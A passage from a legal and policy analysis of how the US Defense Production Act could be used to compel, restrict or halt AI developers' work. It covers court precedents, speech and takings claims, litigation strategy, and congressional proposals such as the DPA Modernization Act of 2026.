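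| Past use | No president had used the law for tariffs in about 50 years | Presidents have rationed materials and redirected supplies, but have never halted AI development |
| Stakes | A projected $4 trillion reduction in the deficit | Possibly hundreds of billions of dollars of investment |
| Congress's usual practice | Explicit tariff powers with caps and time limits | Explicit licensing laws for dangerous technology, such as nuclear reactors |

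The government's best answer is that the DPA explicitly authorizes it to compel companies. Rozenshtein calls the DPA "an explicit economic-direction statute." The Court also contrasted the emergency law with an older trade law that gives the President sweeping discretion. The DPA's allocation clause reads more like the older law, since it lets the President allocate services "to such extent as he shall deem necessary or appropriate." The government could also argue that Roberts left room for broader readings of other powers that affect foreign affairs, because he stressed that the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose tariffs in peacetime.

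But the older trade law mentions import duties by name, while the DPA doesn't mention safety standards for research. A developer could accept that Congress clearly authorized some compulsion and still deny that it authorized this kind. The power to decide who gets scarce chips may not clearly include the power to decide whether anyone may train a model with them.

The cost of the order also matters. Ward, who runs an industrial base office at the Pentagon, suggests from past cases that a cost of around $50 billion could trigger the doctrine, though he admits a dollar threshold oversimplifies it. A $60 million order for computing time would fall far below that amount, while a national halt to large training runs might exceed it.

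An essay in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) argues that the tariff decision left the doctrine weaker, because Justice Barrett now treats it as ordinary interpretation and nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests he needed it to reach his result. A weaker doctrine may not help the government much, because a judge who ignored it would still have to decide whether "allocate" can mean "stop."

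The Supreme Court also ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Commerce Department therefore can't settle the meaning of "allocate" by writing a rule that lets it halt production.

### Is training a model a form of speech?

A developer could also argue that an order to retrain its model violates its freedom of speech. By training a model to refuse some requests and answer others carefully, the developer influences what the model says, much as an editor decides what a newspaper prints.

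The best recent precedent for this argument is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent the cases back to lower courts, but a majority said that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed according to its own content rules. Rozenshtein notes that several justices questioned how far this principle extends. Justice Barrett wondered whether the same protection would apply if a platform left such decisions to an AI tool.

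In older cases, courts gave computer code some protection as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did. *Corley* fits model weights better than *Junger* does, because nobody can learn an idea by reading trillions of numbers, and an official worried about cyberattacks is concerned with what the model can do.

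The government could also cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which law schools objected to helping military recruiters while the armed forces excluded openly gay people. The Supreme Court held that giving recruiters the same access as other employers did not make the schools endorse the military's views. The government would say that supplying a model to the Pentagon doesn't make the developer endorse how the Pentagon uses it.

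This reply is strong when the military wants an existing model without contractual restrictions, but weaker when it wants a model retrained, because the law schools didn't have to create anything. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Court held that Colorado couldn't make a designer create wedding websites with messages she opposed. A developer would compare retraining to designing the website. The government would answer that a model analyzing radar images on a classified network has no audience to persuade and may express nothing.

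The speech claim would probably be strongest against an order to change the political opinions in a public chatbot's answers. It would be weakest against an order to keep the weights on a secure server, because that order would leave the company free to train the model as it likes.

### Apple's unlocking software

Apple made a similar speech argument in 2016 but never got a ruling on it. After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, the FBI wanted to open an attacker's iPhone. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software disabling a feature that could erase the phone after ten wrong passcodes. Apple objected that the order would conscript its engineers and compel speech by making them write code. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case.

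The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789. In an earlier case under that law, *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court considered how closely the company was connected to the investigation, how heavy the burden was and whether the government needed its help.

The DPA gives the government a stronger legal basis than it had against Apple, and a developer couldn't defeat a valid rated order just by showing that it was burdensome. But Apple's objections would still have some force against an order to retrain a model.

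### Would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. An ordinary rated order seldom raises the issue, because the government pays the company's usual price.

A government demand for a copy of a model's weights would raise a takings question. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that a trade secret can be property, so a developer could claim that the government had taken part of the weights' value. That amount would be hard to determine because the developer would still have the original, and frontier developers rarely sell their best weights, so there is no market price to use.

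Compensation is also an unreliable remedy for an illegal order. In *Youngstown*, the government argued that the steel companies could wait and recover their losses later. The Court replied that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover for property officials took unlawfully, and that the damage to a working business would be hard to measure. A developer that thinks an order is illegal should therefore try to stop it rather than rely on compensation later.

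A developer would have a weaker claim to compensation for a halted training run. During the Second World War, the War Production Board closed gold mines to free miners and equipment for more urgent work. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the government had taken nothing, because it had not occupied or used the mines. A developer could respond that closing the mines freed workers the war effort needed, while halting a training run would leave its data center idle.

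Customers might not be compensated either. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's output during the First World War, and a company with a contract to buy some of that steel sued for its loss. The Court held that the government didn't owe it any compensation. A bank that lost its computing time to a rated order could be in the same position, and the DPA would also prevent it from recovering damages from the cloud company.

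### Rules without the usual procedure

The rulemaking provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act normally require federal agencies to propose a rule, invite comments and explain their final decision. Section 709 of the DPA exempts regulations under the DPA from those provisions but sets out a shorter process. An agency must publish the regulation and allow at least 30 days for comment. If urgent circumstances make that impracticable, it can issue a temporary regulation immediately and take comments before making it final.

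If a war cut off supplies from Taiwan, the Commerce Department could begin rationing chips within days. It would find it harder to justify issuing a permanent security standard for model weights without waiting 30 days.

The exemption doesn't cover the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that lets people challenge agency actions in court, so a judge can still set aside a department's order if it is arbitrary or goes beyond the statute that authorizes it. Challengers normally sue the secretary who issued the order, because the Supreme Court has held that the President is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act.

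### How judges have treated DPA orders

Courts have been fairly lenient with companies that delayed civilian contracts for military work. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered dozens of jets late to Eastern Air Lines, partly because officials had pressed it to put military orders first. A jury awarded the airline more than $24 million. In 1976 a federal appeals court threw out the verdict and held that the DPA could protect the manufacturer even when officials had made their requests informally.

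A cloud company shouldn't rely on an informal government request, though. Families of meat plant workers who had died of Covid sued Tyson Foods. The company cited President Trump's DPA order on meat supplies and argued that federal courts should hear the suits because it had acted under federal direction. Appeals courts rejected this in 2021 and 2022, finding that officials had encouraged the company to stay open but hadn't directed its work.

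The DPA also doesn't promise to reimburse a company for injury claims. Chemical companies made the herbicide Agent Orange for the military under priority contracts, settled with veterans who blamed it for their illnesses, and then sought reimbursement from the government. In *Hercules Inc. v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused, because section 707 of the Act provides a defense but not a right to reimbursement. An AI developer that feared similar claims would need to negotiate a promise of reimbursement before it delivered the model.

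The broadest recent ruling concerns an oil pipeline in Santa Barbara County, California, that had been idle since a 2015 spill. Its new owner, Sable Offshore, lacked the state approvals needed to restart it. On March 3, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026) concluded that a DPA order can override state law. Ten days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered Sable to restart the pipeline.

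A state court ruled in April that Wright's order didn't lift its injunction against Sable, according to the California Governor's Office (2026). But on August 19, federal judge Stephen Wilson held that the order overrides "any state law that conflicts with Sable's ability to operate" the onshore pipeline, as quoted in the Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal judge allows Sable Offshore to continue California pipeline operations*. He still made Sable pay almost $1.5 million for violating a court-approved settlement.

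*Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that Judge Dolly Gee had read the Act more narrowly in a related case that July. She saw it as a power to put some contracts ahead of others, and Sable had not shown her any contracts that would be displaced. She didn't decide whether the Act overrides state law. A former Justice Department lawyer told Goldberg that no court had read the Act as broadly as Wilson did. California has appealed Wilson's ruling.

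If Wilson's reading holds up in court, the government could use an allocation order to make a company run a facility, and would not have to show that a defense contract needed priority. The order could also override state requirements that stood in the way. Despite Baker's doubts, a data center under such an order might be exempt from California's limits on diesel generators, and perhaps from a state's requirement to audit AI models. Beveridge & Diamond's *New DOJ OLC Opinion Authorizes Broad Use of the Defense Production Act* notes that the Justice Department's reasoning could also apply to contractual obstacles.

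The case is a less useful guide to a dispute with an unwilling developer. According to California's complaint, Sable had asked for the order. Wright also wanted more oil, and the Act's ordinary purpose is to increase supply. A halt to training would reduce what the developer produces.

Wilson's opinion does help companies on one point. Baker doubted that section 707 can protect them from injury claims, but Wilson wrote that if the *Hercules* decision means the section never does, the decision is inconsistent with the section's text.

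### Challenging an order

A developer that complied under protest, as the steel companies did, would first ask for a temporary restraining order, which Rozenshtein says a court can sometimes grant within days. The developer would then ask for a preliminary injunction, which would last until the judge decided the case.

Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a developer seeking an early injunction would have to show that it was likely to win, that it would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favored it. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court let the Navy continue training with sonar despite the risk to whales, so a developer should expect military needs to count heavily. Anthropic won an early injunction in California, but the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other exclusion and described the harm as financial.

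Suppose the Pentagon ordered a developer to provide priority access to its public model and to train a second version without safeguards. The developer would struggle to block the first demand, because the Act clearly allows it and the government would pay. It would have a better case against the second. Money wouldn't make up for any loss of free speech rights while the case went on, and the developer might never be able to retrieve an unsafe model once the Pentagon had distributed copies.

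The Pentagon would reply with sworn statements from commanders that lives were at risk. These would be more persuasive if officials had looked for another supplier first. A judge might also ask why the military needed the model that week if it had spent the previous four months negotiating over it.

Timing could matter as much as the law. In 1952 the district court blocked the steel seizure on April 30, but an appeals court suspended the injunction the same day, so the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court ruled on June 2. In the pipeline case, oil had been flowing since March when California asked for an injunction on May 1. Judge Wilson refused it 110 days later, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. Wright*.

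In 110 days, a developer could lose much of what it was trying to protect. If it had to hand over its weights and later won in court, it would have no proof that officials had deleted every copy. Its lawyers might therefore offer a compromise in which the Pentagon gets priority access to the existing model while the court considers the demand for a new one.

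## Will Congress keep these powers, and in what form?

Congress will probably renew the Defense Production Act (DPA), but lately it has extended the Act only for months at a time. As of December 8, 2026, the Act's main powers were due to expire on December 11. A House bill would extend them to 2031 with new limits, some of which are weaker than they look.

### The sunset clause

The DPA's sunset clause, Section 717, ends most of the Act on a set date unless Congress extends it. Congress has renewed expiring provisions at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it has let them lapse at least twice in the past 40 years. The first lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, spanned the Gulf War, and President George H. W. Bush relied on other statutes to prioritize military orders. The second began in October 2025, when a six-year extension ran out during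 a government shutdown. That lapse ended on November 12, when the President signed *Public Law 119-37* (2025).

| Law | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| Defense policy act for fiscal 2019 | September 30, 2025 |
| Stopgap funding law, November 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| Defense policy act for fiscal 2026, December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Stopgap funding law, September 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

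Short extensions give Congress time to debate changes, but they make it hard to plan anything under the Act. Two of the last three extensions added less than three months, while the presidential determination alone for Title III purchases can take six to 12 months.

### What survives a lapse

The sunset clause exempts four sections of the DPA, which matter for AI in different ways:

- **Section 104** limits the Act's other powers, for instance by prohibiting wage and price controls, so it does little while they are gone.
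- **Section 707** would still protect a cloud company from damages if it had postponed a customer's work to fill a rated order before the lapse.
- **Section 708** would let developers keep following shared security standards under an approved voluntary agreement without losing their antitrust defense.
- **Section 721** would still let the President block a foreign purchase of an AI developer.

During a lapse, the government can't use the DPA to issue new rated orders, allocate chips or pay for secure hardware. It may still be able to demand reports, because section 705, as worded, lasts two years longer than the rest of the Act.

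The lapse could also cause problems for the sections that survive. Section 708 depends on the term "national defense," but the definition is in section 702, which lapses. A court would probably still understand the term, but a company relying on the antitrust defense would prefer not to have to litigate the question.

The timing of the extensions also affected the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA, less than four weeks after it would have lapsed without the extension Congress passed in December. The threat would not have been credible in October 2025, when the Act had lapsed.

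### The December deadline

Congress chose December 11 as part of a summer deal to avoid a government shutdown before the midterm elections (Cohen, *BGOV Budget*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) lists the DPA extension between those for food aid and chemical fees. The House passed the stopgap bill 370 to 48 on September 1 (Edwards, *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11*, 2026).

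As of December 8, neither the defense policy bill for fiscal 2027 nor another stopgap had moved the date. Both chambers released new bills that day, but none had become law:

- The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would fund the government until March 19, 2027.
- The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a similar stopgap, along with a separate bill to extend various expiring programs.
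- The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the defense bill. The House released its own version, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two still differed.

Anyone who wants to use the DPA after December 11 should first check whether Congress passed an extension. Another short extension seems more likely than a long lapse, since Congress passed each of the last three in a year-end or stopgap bill.

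The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which also matters for AI security, has the same deadline. It gives companies legal safeguards when they share data about threats. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the House stopgap would extend the law, which has already lapsed a handful of times in two years. Without it, an AI developer would have less legal protection when warning a rival about hackers.

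The defense bill also has AI security provisions that don't depend on the DPA. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot program on automated tools for managing the security of AI systems' data. It also calls for a study of the Pentagon's semiconductor requirements, which might help officials show the kind of shortage that Title III funding requires.

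### The DPA Modernization Act

Another short extension would leave the DPA's powers as they are, while the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would rewrite many of them. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced the bill in February 2026 with sponsors from both parties, and the House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. No senator had introduced a companion bill by August 13, according to the Congressional Research Service.

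Here is how its main changes would have affected President Biden's 2023 order requiring AI developers to report on their models, and the Pentagon's 2026 threat to Anthropic:

| Change | 2023 reporting order | 2026 threat |
|---|---|---|
| Ties Title I to declared emergencies | No effect, because the order used section 705 | The President might have needed to declare an emergency first |
| Raises maximum fines from $10,000 to $100,000 | A higher fine for withholding information | A higher fine for defying an order |
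| Keeps government stakes in companies below 15 percent | No effect | No effect |
| Creates a subcommittee on emerging technology | Possible advice on what to ask | Possible advice, but no veto |
| Extends the Act to September 30, 2031 | Reports could have continued past 2025 without a new vote | The Pentagon could have repeated the threat for years |

### Orders outside an emergency

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would let the President use section 101(b), which covers only the general distribution of materials in the civilian market, only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Research Service reads this limit as applying to all of Title I. But an ordinary rated order relies on section 101(a), so under the bill the Pentagon could apparently still have ordered priority access to Anthropic's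 model, Claude, without any emergency.

The narrower reading also makes more practical sense. Most rated orders are for routine military purchases, and it is hard to believe that 41 members of Congress unanimously meant to stop them when there is no emergency. If the sponsors want to confine all of Title I to emergencies, they should put the condition in section 101(a).

Even the broader reading would have been fairly easy to satisfy, because the President declares national emergencies himself. But the order would have had to address the emergency, so the energy emergency President Trump declared in 2025 wouldn't have been enough. He would have had to declare a new one and explain why two contractual restrictions on a chatbot created a national emergency.

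The bill's only change to section 101(a) would be to delete "or appropriate" from the phrase "necessary or appropriate." Under that wording, Anthropic could have argued that the Pentagon found removing the restrictions merely convenient rather than necessary. The argument would have been difficult to win, because the section would still let the President decide what he "deems necessary."

Other parts of the bill would have helped the Pentagon by letting officials waive or revise regulations to speed up the procurement of "critical technologies," as defined in the rules on foreign investment. That definition covers some export-controlled technologies, which might include a frontier model. If so, officials could have tried to waive the Commerce Department rule that lets a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply.

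The bill would also require anyone challenging an action under the DPA to sue in the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic won one of its exclusion cases in a California district court and lost the other in the D.C. Circuit. A developer fighting an order to retrain its model could not sue in California. Its case would go straight to an appeals court, which normally works from a written record and doesn't hear witnesses. That could make it harder to expose weak official claims, such as the Pentagon's assertion that Anthropic had a kill switch.

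Finally, the bill would limit control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, which the President could extend by up to 180 days. That is long enough for the current order on scrap metals, but a war over Taiwan could cut off advanced chips for longer than 18 months, and new factories take years to build. Congress might want to allow further extensions, with a vote required for each one.

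### Reports and fines

The bill would more clearly restrict the government's power to demand information than its power to give orders. Section 705 now lets the President demand information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to administering the Act. The bill would keep only "necessary," so a judge would have more room to disagree with the President. Information demanded for a study of an industry would have to be "essential" to the study.

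The 2023 order's questions about how developers guard their model weights might pass this test, since officials can't judge the security of a critical supplier without asking. Commerce's later proposal to ask about any activities or risks that raise national security concerns would be much harder to defend, because officials can't easily show that an answer is essential before they have decided on the question.

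The bill would also bar officials from using section 705 to collect sensitive personal information that could harm someone if it leaked. Officials could still survey companies about how many employees can copy a model's weights, but requesting those employees' names and home addresses might be illegal, because foreign spies could use the list to choose whom to bribe or threaten. This limit seems sensible, because officials rarely need names to judge whether too many people have access.

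The higher maximum fine of $100,000 would make little difference to a frontier developer, because it would buy only about three AI chips. The bill leaves the maximum prison term unchanged. The maximum fine for officials who leak confidential answers would also rise to $100,000.

For AI security, these priorities seem backward. Requiring a company to report how it protects its weights is less intrusive than ordering it to change its product, and it addresses theft more directly. Congress could narrow the open-ended parts of section 705 and still expressly allow questions about frontier model security.

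### Easier voluntary agreements

The bill would make it quicker to set up voluntary agreements under section 708. An official would no longer have to consult the antitrust agencies at least ten days before talking to companies. The bill would also delete the paragraph that requires public notice and a full transcript of meetings held to draft an agreement. Officials could still put such safeguards in their own rules.

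AI developers might agree sooner on how to protect weights as a result. But the public would have less reason to trust the agreement, especially if the companies also discussed delaying new models. Keeping the transcript would take little time and would help the Attorney General notice if a security meeting turned into a discussion of prices.

### Shares and funding

The 15 percent limit is a response to investments such as the Pentagon's purchase of shares in the mining company MP Materials. The limit might never matter for a large AI developer, because a 15 percent stake in a developer worth $400 billion would cost $60 billion, about twice what the Pentagon requested for all DPA activities in 2027.

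A bigger obstacle would be that the government could buy shares only after the manager of the DPA Fund reported that the company couldn't raise more equity privately on reasonable terms. A frontier developer with investors competing to buy its shares would fail this test, but a small maker of tamper-resistant chips might pass. After buying shares, the government would have to try to sell them as soon as commercially feasible.

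The bill's rules for buying shares under section 303 would also largely settle the argument over whether that section allows such purchases. In June, the Senate defense panel instead proposed an oversight board and briefings for the Pentagon's investments, according to Williams.

The bill would make smaller security projects easier to fund. An Act of Congress is now required when purchases to address one shortage exceed $50 million. The bill would instead require only that Congress be notified when they exceed $100 million. In exchange, the President would lose the power to waive Title III's main requirements.

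### A place for AI in the Act

The new Subcommittee on Emerging Technology would be part of the Defense Production Act Committee, a group of officials from different agencies. The subcommittee would consider AI, semiconductors, biotechnology and several other fields before deciding which technologies to cover. It would then study how those technologies affect activities essential to national defense, and how agencies and industry could use them to improve efficiency and fill gaps in supply.

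This is mostly a plan for using AI, with little about protecting it. The subcommittee could study whether the theft of model weights threatens defense programs, but it couldn't make a developer answer questions or secure its servers. Its parent committee also has a weak record. Congress told the President in 2009 to appoint the committee's executive director, and no president ever did. The bill would give that job to the White House budget director, who already has a heavy workload.

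The bill would also expand the definition of national defense to include preparing for and responding to public health emergencies, and this change might matter more. Officials could then justify a program to test whether AI models can help someone start a pandemic, and they would not have to show that the threat comes from terrorists.

### Who wants what

Opinions about the DPA tend to depend on who is using it. In March 2024, a Republican-led House subcommittee held a hearing called "White House Overreach on AI," and the party's platform that year promised to repeal Biden's AI order. Some members of Congress also opposed Biden's use of the Act for clean energy. President Trump revoked the AI order, but his administration has used the same Act for coal plants and pipelines and threatened to use it against an AI company.

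Democrats have their own complaints about President Trump's use of the DPA. Senator Jack Reed questioned the legal basis for buying shares in companies, and California's Democratic governor is fighting the order that restarted an oil pipeline. The ultimatum to Anthropic also gives Democrats reason to worry about coercion of AI companies. But Biden's reporting order relied on the DPA too, so if they narrow section 705 now, a future Democratic president may want the authority they removed.

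Supporters of a stronger Act care more about money and speed. The Pentagon asked Congress in 2024 to let the DPA Fund carry over $1 billion a year instead of $750 million, and the House bill would allow $2 billion. Researchers at the Hudson Institute want officials to use purchase commitments more. The bill would keep the power to make these commitments but move the decision from the President to a member of the Defense Production Act Committee, which might make the power quicker to use.

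Free-market critics would like some of the bill's provisions, including a one-year limit on subsidies and a ban on Title III help for companies in which the President, the Vice President, committee members or their close relatives hold a large stake. But it would also enlarge the fund and broaden a definition of national defense that Grabow already considers far too broad. A separate Senate bill would add housing to the definition, which supports his point.

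The unanimous committee vote suggests that the parties could agree on a long renewal. They have little time to pass this bill, which will expire when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then take control of Senate committees, so any new version will need their support. Even a long renewal might leave the hardest AI questions to the courts, because H.R. 7688 would not settle whether the government can make a developer retrain a model or stop training one.
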